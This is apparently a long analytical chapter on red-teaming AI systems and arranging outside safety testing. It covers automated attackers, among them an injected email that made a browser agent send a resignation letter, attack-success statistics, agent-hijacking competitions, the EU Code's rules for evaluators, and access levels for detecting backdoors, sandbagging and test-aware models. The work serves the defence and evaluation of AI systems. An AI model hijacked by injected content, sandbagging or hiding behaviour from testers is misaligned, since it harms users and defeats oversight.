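OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adaptive attacker that the company built to target its Atlas browser agent, which reads web pages and email and acts on the user's behalf. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded successful attacks. It proposes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would reason and act in response. The attacker revises the injection and retries several times before settling on a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

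In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI also reported attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. It trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but published no success rates from before and after, so readers cannot tell how much these changes helped.

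In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a system that attacks a model and builds on the attacks that work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026). OpenAI trained it together with defending models, so that each side improved against the other. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

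This is strong evidence that automated attackers can outperform people when somebody has defined the scenario and the goal. Some of the advantage may come from GPT-Red's ability to make far more attempts than a human team. The comparison also doesn't test whether GPT-Red can identify harms that nobody has specified.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model failed one-sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, a model from four months earlier. This is a large improvement, but the ratio doesn't show how many failures remain. If the failure rate fell from 6% to 1%, for example, a busy service would still have many successful attacks a day.

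Most programmes need both kinds of tester. Reflection bought 1,500 hours of human red teaming for its Beam model from two firms. Its own staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, working from a list of 19 families of attack. They also used automated attackers to widen coverage in some areas, then reviewed the violations an automated attacker had produced. Reflection also commissioned tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade learned partly from techniques people had invented in Gray Swan's public competitions.

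An automated attacker can miss some weaknesses. Gray Swan used Claude models as targets when training the version of Shade that plants injections, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution when comparing Shade's results across models. A firm that always uses the same attacker may make its product robust mainly against that attacker.

### How many attempts are enough

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden result. Even a low rate can be a serious problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

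1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1%, 100 attempts give the attacker a 9.5% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts give 63%.

The same reasoning shows which success rates a team can rule out when every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 attempts without a success rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit at this confidence level. A team therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%.

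In one of Reflection's prompt injection tests, for example, Beam resisted all the attacks in 560 episodes when given an extra instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material. The shortcut gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the failure rate. Reflection warns that 0.00% means no observed successes, not a zero failure rate against other attacks. The real uncertainty is larger than the shortcut suggests, because the episodes used the same attack message and drew on only 60 user tasks.

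Attempts are not independent when they are near-copies of one another, and a tester learns little more from a thousand of them than from the first few. Independence also fails when attackers learn from each reply. Later attempts are then more likely to succeed than earlier ones, so the formula understates the danger.

Differences between scenarios also matter, because the same average can reflect different risks. An average attack success rate of 1% across 100 scenarios could mean that every scenario has a 1% rate, in which case 100 attempts on any one of them have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. It could also mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, in which case an attacker who finds the weak scenario needs only one attempt.

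A second useful measure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, often called the *break rate*. Gray Swan's Shade made up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual attempts rarely worked in any area, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios on cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection. In biology and chemistry, it did so in fewer than half. The attack success rate alone would have made Beam look much safer.

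Both figures can vary with the session and the questions used. Srivastava and colleagues note that a success rate from a single session may not be reproducible and recommend averaging several runs. They also warn against comparing rates between applications if the questions don't fit the applications' subject matter. For example, a banking assistant that refuses to discuss explosives may still disclose account details it should protect.

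### What two public competitions found

The largest public tests use these measures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants tried to make anonymous agents break their stated policies. The agents had simulated tools, and examples included a shopping assistant and an agent with access to medical records. Automated judges made the first decision, and experts from government institutes could review appeals. Gray Swan held a successor competition in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues describe.

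| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Type of attack | Direct and indirect | Indirect only |
| Usual test of success | The agent broke its policy | The agent took a harmful action and its reply hid this |

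In the first competition, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, so a firm that tests its agent only through the chat box may miss the kind of attack more likely to succeed. The overall success rate was 12.7%, although dividing successes by attempts gives only about 3.4%. The paper's rates are per user session, which probably explains most of the gap. Anyone quoting an attack success rate should state the denominator.

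The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. One attack per scenario was enough to break 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke close to 100% for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked on some model. They reflect what an attacker with a good collection of attacks can do, rather than a beginner.

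Attacks succeeded against every model in the second competition, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They made about 12,000 attempts on it, or roughly 324 per scenario. If those attempts had been evenly spread and independent, each with a 0.5% chance of success, participants would be expected to break Opus in about 30 scenarios. They broke it in only 13, so the successes must have clustered in scenarios where Opus was weak or where participants tried harder. An average over all scenarios would hide both the weak ones and the strong ones.

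A test suite of attacks collected from weak models may make a strong model look better than it is. In these results, attacks that had beaten Opus worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had beaten the most vulnerable models rarely worked on Opus. A firm also can't assume that a more capable replacement will be safer, because the correlation between capability and attack success in the second competition was weak and not statistically significant.

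These figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. In the second competition, attackers could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which real attackers often don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and they did not study attackers who build up pressure over several turns. The models tested are also now out of date. Because fixed tests quickly become outdated, Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. NIST, whose testing centre CAISI took part in the research, values such contests for showing how well systems resist people who keep inventing new attacks.

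### From a finding to a lasting repair

A useful log entry lets someone else repeat the attack. It records the exact input, the model and system versions, the settings, how many times the tester tried the attack and how often it worked. It also records the harm, how serious it is, who must deal with it and by when.

The repair can change the model or the system around it. Retraining the model may help against many versions of an attack, but the laboratory usually has to do it. The software firm can more easily adjust its filter or instructions, but its best option is to remove a permission. For example, if the ordering system requires the customer to confirm any cancellation, a planted instruction to cancel fails however the attacker words it.

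Repeating the original attack once is not enough to confirm the repair, because many attacks work only some of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the same models, many failed. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun would fail 50% of the time even without a repair, but five reruns in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time.

The team should then try variations that the person making the repair has not seen, and then ordinary requests to check for side effects. Reflection did something like this last step when it tested its instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material. In one test, the attack success rate fell from 3.1% to 0.3%, and completion of normal tasks fell by one percentage point. In the other, the success rate fell from 3.6% to zero, and normal completion rose by 1.7 points, or about one task in 60. The instruction therefore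 seems to interfere very little with normal tasks, at least in tests with the one attack Reflection used.

The firm then adds the attack to the suite and reruns it after any change to the model, instructions, tools or filters, because an update can bring back a weakness that was fixed a year ago.

A test suite gradually becomes a poor measure of safety if nobody adds to it. Reflection tested 13 models with fixed scenarios in which an agent had to continue or refuse a harmful task. Eight of them, including Beam, scored a perfect 0.0%. Reflection then used an attacker that adapted to each reply, and the same eight models complied with harmful requests in 4.4% to 37.0% of cases. The two tests used different scenarios and scoring, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference. Still, the fixed test gave the same score to fairly robust models and very weak ones. If a system has passed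 every test in a suite for months but a new tester gets past its safeguards in an afternoon, the suite is probably out of date.

Some repairs stop only the attacks that led to them, and the usual sign is that a reworded version still works. Dziemian and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that adaptive attacks have defeated defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one way to look for this problem, a competition in which people attacked ten models and five published defences. To score, a participant had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attackers in the same study had only to achieve the attacker's goal. Comparing the two sets of results directly would therefore understate how well the people did.

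The same caution applies to Zhu and Yang's work. They turned the dangerous patterns their attacker had found into a live check on the agent's actions, and that attacker's success rate fell to 0.0%. This is a good use of red-team findings, but a check built from one attacker's patterns should do well against that attacker. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who has studied the check.

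The most common failure is that nobody takes responsibility for fixing a finding. The software firm may think the toxicologist's unsafe answer is the laboratory's problem, while the laboratory blames the firm's instructions. The log entry stays open, and the next version gives the same unsafe answer. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if organisations don't track, prioritise, fix and recheck what it finds. One named person should therefore have the authority to order the repair or switch off the feature, and someone else should run the tests before closing the entry. If the firm accepts a weakness, it should record in the log who decided and why.

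### Why NIST says the work cannot stop

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, concludes from experience that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". It recommends repeated rounds of breaking and fixing to make attacks more expensive. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev gives a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, released as a preprint in December 2025 and published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in 2026. NIST announced the argument in June 2026.

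In his preprint, Vassilev begins the proof with a policy that prohibits some prompts and a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof of it. He assumes that everything the AI system does is computation. In the first version of the argument, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited. The policy then prohibits infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a prohibited prompt produces a longer prompt that is also prohibited.

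For any number n, the statement "no program of length n or less can print this prompt" is true of infinitely many prohibited prompts, because there are only finitely many programs that short and each prints at most one prompt. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. Somebody could then write a program that searches through all prohibited prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints the prompt it applies to. That program would need a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which is short to write down (a million takes only 20 binary digits). For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n, yet it would print a prompt that no program of length n or less can print, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements about prohibited prompts that the checker can never verify.

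The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Vassilev also gives a version of the argument for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. It assumes that the prompts vastly outnumber the rules, and he notes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST's announcement says that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust". This goes further than the proof does. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that can print a prompt, while a filter has to detect whether the prompt is harmful and can block it without any information about those programs. A system that refuses every prompt also follows a finite rule, and nobody can jailbreak it, although it would be useless.

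The theorem implies that jailbreaks are unavoidable only if we also assume that a useful system must answer many requests and that no set of rules can always separate the harmful ones from the rest. Vassilev gives good reasons to believe this, mainly the many ways people can disguise a request in ordinary language. But these are observations about language and current systems, which the theorem does not prove.

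In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether programs written by an AI may run. The paper proves that, for a requirement such as "never perform the forbidden action", no finite set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Monitoring a program can reveal a violation, but a clean record so far doesn't show that the program will never commit one. Red teaming has the same asymmetry, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that there is none.

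Pérez-Acle's result is also about the worst case. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty was not typical and came from programs designed to cause it. A time limit makes every program checkable, but checking some of them takes nearly as long as running them to the limit. A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by approving only programs it can verify, though it will then turn away some safe ones.

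Neither theorem shows how many weaknesses a particular product has, how hard they are to find or how often a company should look for them. The competitions and adaptive attackers provide a stronger case for continued testing, because they kept breaking systems that had passed earlier tests. In line with that evidence, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack gets through. His proof includes no method for finding a working prompt, so each repair can still make an attacker's search longer.

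The aim, he says, is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. The number of hours or attempts a red team's best testers need to find the next working attack is therefore a more useful measure than the number of attacks the team has blocked. If that number stays flat after a year of repairs, the firm is probably fixing individual attacks and leaving the underlying weakness in place.

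## Arranging tests with outside parties

A company's own red team usually works from the same documents as the developers and answers to the same managers, so it may share their blind spots, and a customer or regulator has some reason to doubt a favourable result. In *coordinated testing*, two or more organisations agree on access, methods, confidentiality and what happens to the findings. The pharmacy's software firm did this on a small scale when it gave an outside toxicologist access to its assistant on agreed terms.

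### Who can do the testing

A provider can hire a specialist evaluator, which is usually the quickest option because the contract can follow the release schedule. But the evaluator may hope for another contract, and the provider decides how much the evaluator sees and for how long.

A government institute doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, and it can draw on classified knowledge, for example about weapons. Providers may also trust it with more information. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK's AISI and the US centre CAISI details of their safeguards' design and known weaknesses. Government testers can still be short of time; AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A government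 may also have political reasons to withhold a result.

Rival developers already have the expertise and test suites to test each other's models, but each would gain if the other's model looked bad, and neither wants to show a competitor how its model works.

Joint exercises between countries take months to plan, so they are of little use for deciding whether to release a model next week. They are more useful for checking whether a test gives the same result when different people run it.

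| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Speed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluator | Set by the contract, often limited | Weaker if the evaluator needs repeat business | Fast | Set by the contract |
| Government institute | Can include weakened safeguards and confidential details | No commercial tie, but open to political pressure | Depends on staff and on when the provider grants access | The government decides |
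| Rival developer | Mostly what customers get, with some filters relaxed | Not under the provider's control, but a competitor | Fairly fast | Both sides must agree |
| Joint exercise between countries | Mostly models that are already public | Several governments can check one another | Slow | Usually methods and general findings |

A provider can combine these. The US and UK institutes, for instance, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its full release in December 2024.

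### The EU Code before release

The EU Code has the most detailed rules on outside testing. Under Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider must have qualified independent external evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, as well as running its own tests. This is part of the full risk assessment the provider must complete before putting the model on the market.

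Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify whether a testing fee creates financial dependence. Presumably it doesn't exclude every paid evaluator, since the definition mentions contractual safeguards as one way of protecting independence. A firm that earned most of its income from one laboratory would probably not qualify as independent of that laboratory. A competitor might well qualify, because the definition concerns dependence on the provider, not rivalry with it.

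The evaluator also needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. The provider must supply enough access, information, computing power and time. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5's outside testers had about a quarter of that time, although the model came out only weeks after the Code's duties began to apply.

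One of two exemptions lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the provider must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. The reference can be a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025, which may never have had an outside evaluation. This allowance matters less as capabilities rise, because fewer new models will score as low as one from early 2025.

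The other exemption covers a provider that looks for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be. A provider could deter evaluators by offering too little time or demanding too much secrecy, so the AI Office would need to see the terms offered to judge whether the search was serious.

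A provider that uses either exemption must justify it in the Model Report. Otherwise, the report must explain the choice of evaluator and include any available evaluation reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The provider must also describe what access the evaluators had, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting is more reliable because evaluators have no reason to present a short testing period, such as four days, as ample.

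### The EU Code after release

Measure 3.5 covers outside testing of models already on the market. The provider must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk, and to its chains of thought. The provider must also give them the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, which might be a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

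Testers need the public version to check the model's safeguards and the helpful-only version to check its abilities. If the public version refuses to help plan a cyberattack, the safeguards worked on that attempt. If the helpful-only version tries to help but produces a useless plan, the model probably lacks the ability, and a jailbreak would do less damage. A tester with only the public version can't easily tell whether a model that refuses could have produced a useful plan.

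The provider must publish suitable criteria for choosing among applicants, but decides for itself how many evaluators are adequate. It may also set different numbers and security rules for each kind of access, so a university group might get the public model while only a handful of vetted organisations get the version without safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies here too.

Providers may not train their models on the evaluators' test inputs or outputs without express permission. A model trained on the questions could pass the test without becoming any safer, and the evaluator would have to write a new one. Before release, the provider also may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of test runs unless the evaluator allows it. The evaluator then has to share enough detail for the provider to fix the problems found, and the two should agree in advance how to do that.

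The Code also bans legal and technical retaliation against evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings. For example, a provider could not sue an evaluator or close the evaluator's account over an embarrassing result. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

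That procedure may not let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, which is often enough to repair a filter but may be too short to retrain a model. A provider could interpret the exception too broadly, since publishing almost any working jailbreak adds some risk. A sensible compromise is to publish the finding on time and hold back the exact wording of the attack.

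These protections cover evaluators of the most advanced models. The toxicologist who tests the pharmacy's assistant has only the protections in her contract, and a customer who finds a flaw by chance has no contract.

### Three levels of access

The Code requires "adequate" access but does not specify what counts as adequate for a particular test. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, AL1 to AL3, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

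AL1 gives *black-box* access, which means the evaluator can send requests and read the replies but cannot look inside the model. AL1 also includes the chain of thought, a helpful-only version, earlier versions from training and the ability to switch input and output filters off. The evaluator is told the system's standing instructions, the safeguards in place and which dangerous topics were in the training data. This is enough to find common jailbreaks and obvious dangerous abilities, but it works poorly for rare or hidden behaviour because the evaluator can try only a tiny share of possible requests.

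AL2 adds *grey-box* access, a partial view of how the model reaches its replies, such as the probability it assigns to each word piece. If a model produces a particular dangerous sentence once in 10,000 replies, a black-box tester needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can get the model's probabilities for that sentence can multiply them to estimate how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear. But this estimate covers only that wording, and the same advice can be worded in many ways.

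At AL2 the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on the evaluator's own data. Brief training on examples of complying with requests can show whether refusal training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. This is especially useful when customers can fine-tune the model too, because they could uncover the ability the same way.

AL3 gives *white-box* access. The evaluator can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, and can use gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output and so help in the search for attacks. The provider also shares full internal test reports and more detail about the training data. This gives the best chance of finding a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) or *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). It would also help with models that recognise when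 they are being tested. Anthropic's investigators used tools for reading internal activity when they measured this recognition in Mythos 5.2, and an outsider would need something close to AL3 to repeat their work.

Deeper access is riskier for the provider. An evaluator might leak a method for bypassing the safeguards, and someone with enough technical detail can work out parts of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with tools that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. The provider can also keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run approved operations remotely. Charnock and colleagues judged that companies could already provide AL2 in January 2026, but that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

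Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests, and they cannot adapt them or repeat failed runs. The proposal is a little inconsistent, because it describes AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests but also assigns it at least 20 business days.

The researchers devised the three levels, which have no legal force. They match AL1 to what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to methods beyond that, and they treat AL1 as the minimum for a provider that has signed. That minimum may be too lenient. Under one of the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Appendix 3.4 also lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should get "as appropriate". So a provider that offered only AL1 for its most capable model would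 need to explain why, at least for the risks on which that model goes beyond earlier ones.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the best-known test between rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models in early summer 2025 and published its results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the ordinary programming interfaces, and each relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that they would not interrupt the tests.

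OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often and made more false statements.

Which of these is better depends on the scoring. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 20 right, while a bolder one answers 90 and gets 50 right. The cautious model makes 10 errors and the bolder one makes 40, so the cautious one looks four times as reliable. The error rates per answer given are much closer, at 33% and 44%. If the score is the number of correct answers, the bolder model wins 50 to 20. The pharmacy should count errors per question, because a wrong dose is worse than "ask the pharmacist".

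Anthropic focused on how models would behave in simulated situations, many of them run by an automated investigator. It found o3 at least as well aligned as its own models on most measures. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users or go along with them inappropriately.

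Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which makes deliberate bias less likely. Unintentional bias is harder to rule out because Anthropic had developed its tests while working on Claude, so they may have suited Claude's usual behaviour or targeted faults that Anthropic had already trained out. The two companies also chose different tests and warned against exact comparisons.

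The exercise could not influence release decisions because all the models were already on sale, but it showed that two competitors can agree on terms and publish unflattering findings. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since both companies have replaced these models several times.

### Joint testing between countries

Government institutes have tried to make test results comparable by running the same tests in several countries. They work through a network set up in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the network's first exercise, they tested one model with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see how small differences in method affected the scores.

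In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested two such models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, and a language model and human readers judged the replies. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automatic judge's reliability also varied, which could partly explain an apparent difference in safety between two languages. The network's full account, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), recommends adapting translations to the local culture, testing the judge's instructions and giving human readers clearer guidelines.

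The pharmacy's software firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. A literal Polish translation of an English test question may use the American name for a painkiller, which no customer in Warsaw would type. A Polish pharmacist should therefore rewrite the question.

The third exercise, in mid-2025, moved on to agents. Participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cybersecurity. The teams ran tasks from public benchmarks on both open and closed models.

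Agents are harder to compare than chatbots because more of the set-up can differ. Two teams may use the same model but give it different tools or allow it a different number of steps or attempts, and any of these can change the result. As in red teaming, an agent may also look safe only because it is incompetent. The teams therefore need to read the record of the agent's actions as well as the score. They also need to fix the settings in advance or vary them deliberately to see how much they affect the result.

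The participants were mainly interested in such questions of method, and their full account, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), does not aim to rank the models, which limits what a buyer can learn from it. It is mainly useful to other testers, who can see which choices they need to record so that someone in another country could repeat the test.

### Testing agreements in the United States

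American government testing is formally voluntary and takes place under two overlapping arrangements. The older one is a set of agreements between CAISI and individual developers. CAISI's predecessor signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. These cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

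The newer arrangement comes from the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days.

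The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", not from the public release, as news reports often say. These partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and the public release may come later. The order also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

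The American order's thirty days is a maximum, while the EU Code gives a similar period, 20 business days, as an example of a suitable minimum. The order's tests measure only cyber capabilities, while the Code also makes providers assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

According to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, a White House official said on 3 August that the government had settled the details of the tests but did not explain how it would measure or report the results. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Representatives of more than ten companies reviewed the framework at the White House on 4 August. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that attendees were still discussing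 whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may have been less final than the announcement suggested. Officials told the companies that the framework would not cover models with downloadable weights for now, and that only companies at the meeting would get the details.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the government reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. But in early November the government declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

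Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do well, or badly, on them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who tests the model, how a developer can dispute a result and what happens to the model afterwards. A bank that gets early access to a "covered" model currently cannot find out what the government checked.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors and that NIST publish criteria for the partners. The agencies would keep the final decision. The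 centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, so they could provide an outside check without making the tests public. This would add time, and because the centres depend on government funding, they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

Whether the framework is really voluntary is also debatable. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, calls it soft compliance, because a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. The government had already shown in June that it could use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, so a developer that declines the tests has to consider what the government might do instead.

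The American tests can also delay other countries' testing. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. AISI later published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so it has not lost early access altogether. But if outside evaluators had to wait while the government used its full 30 days, and the developer then gave them 20 business days, almost two months would pass between finishing a model and releasing it. Running both sets of tests at the same time would avoid most of that delay.

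### Doubts about CAISI's independence

CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, and it may be losing some of its distance from the White House. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

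The Associated Press followed with a longer investigation on 8 November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. It had no permanent leader, after one director lost the job within days in April and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

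Critics told the agency they feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. In a statement that did not address the concern about independence, it said that President Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

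The Associated Press did not report that anyone changed a finding, and a new reporting line doesn't prove interference. The end of publication is the more serious problem, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's results with those of AISI or private evaluators. A provider that relies on CAISI's tests should therefore ask for permission to publish at least the test's scope, its date and the model version, because customers learn very little from "tested by the US government" without those details.

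### What the agreement should settle

Most difficulties in these examples come from matters the parties could have settled before the first test. The table shows what the software firm and the toxicologist might write down for a second round of tests on the pharmacy assistant.

| Term | What they might agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the assistant gives unsafe advice on combining medicines, in English and Polish |
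| Version | The assistant as customers will get it, and a copy with the filter switched off |
| Information | The written instructions, the product catalogue and the list of known failures |
| Time | Twenty working days, starting when both versions work |
| Scoring | Any dose above the leaflet's maximum is unsafe; a second pharmacist decides doubtful cases |
| Limits | No real customers, real orders or systems belonging to anyone else |
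| Test data | No training on her questions, and no reading her logs without permission |
| Urgent findings | She tells a named person at the firm the same day, and the firm tells the laboratory |
| Publication | She may publish 30 working days after reporting; the firm may correct facts and ask her to leave out working attacks |
| Payment | A fixed fee that does not depend on the result |
| Repairs | She gets access again to check them |

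The firm must also ask the laboratory for permission, because the firm's promise not to retaliate doesn't bind the laboratory. The toxicologist's questions will pass through the laboratory's model, where they may look like attempts at poisoning, and an automatic system could suspend the firm's account halfway through the test.

Publication is the term most likely to cause a dispute, because the two sides want different things after a bad result. A right to "review" a report can turn into a right to veto it, so the agreement should set a deadline after which silence counts as consent. It should also let the evaluator state how much access and time she had, so that readers aren't unduly reassured if she found nothing in four days with the public version.

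The model may also change during the test. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive can differ a good deal from the one customers get. The firm should have to tell the toxicologist about every change made after she began testing and give her time to repeat the most important questions on the final version. If the release date leaves no time for that, her report should name the version she tested, and the firm should not present the report as a test of the released version.

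## Keeping tests from harming outsiders

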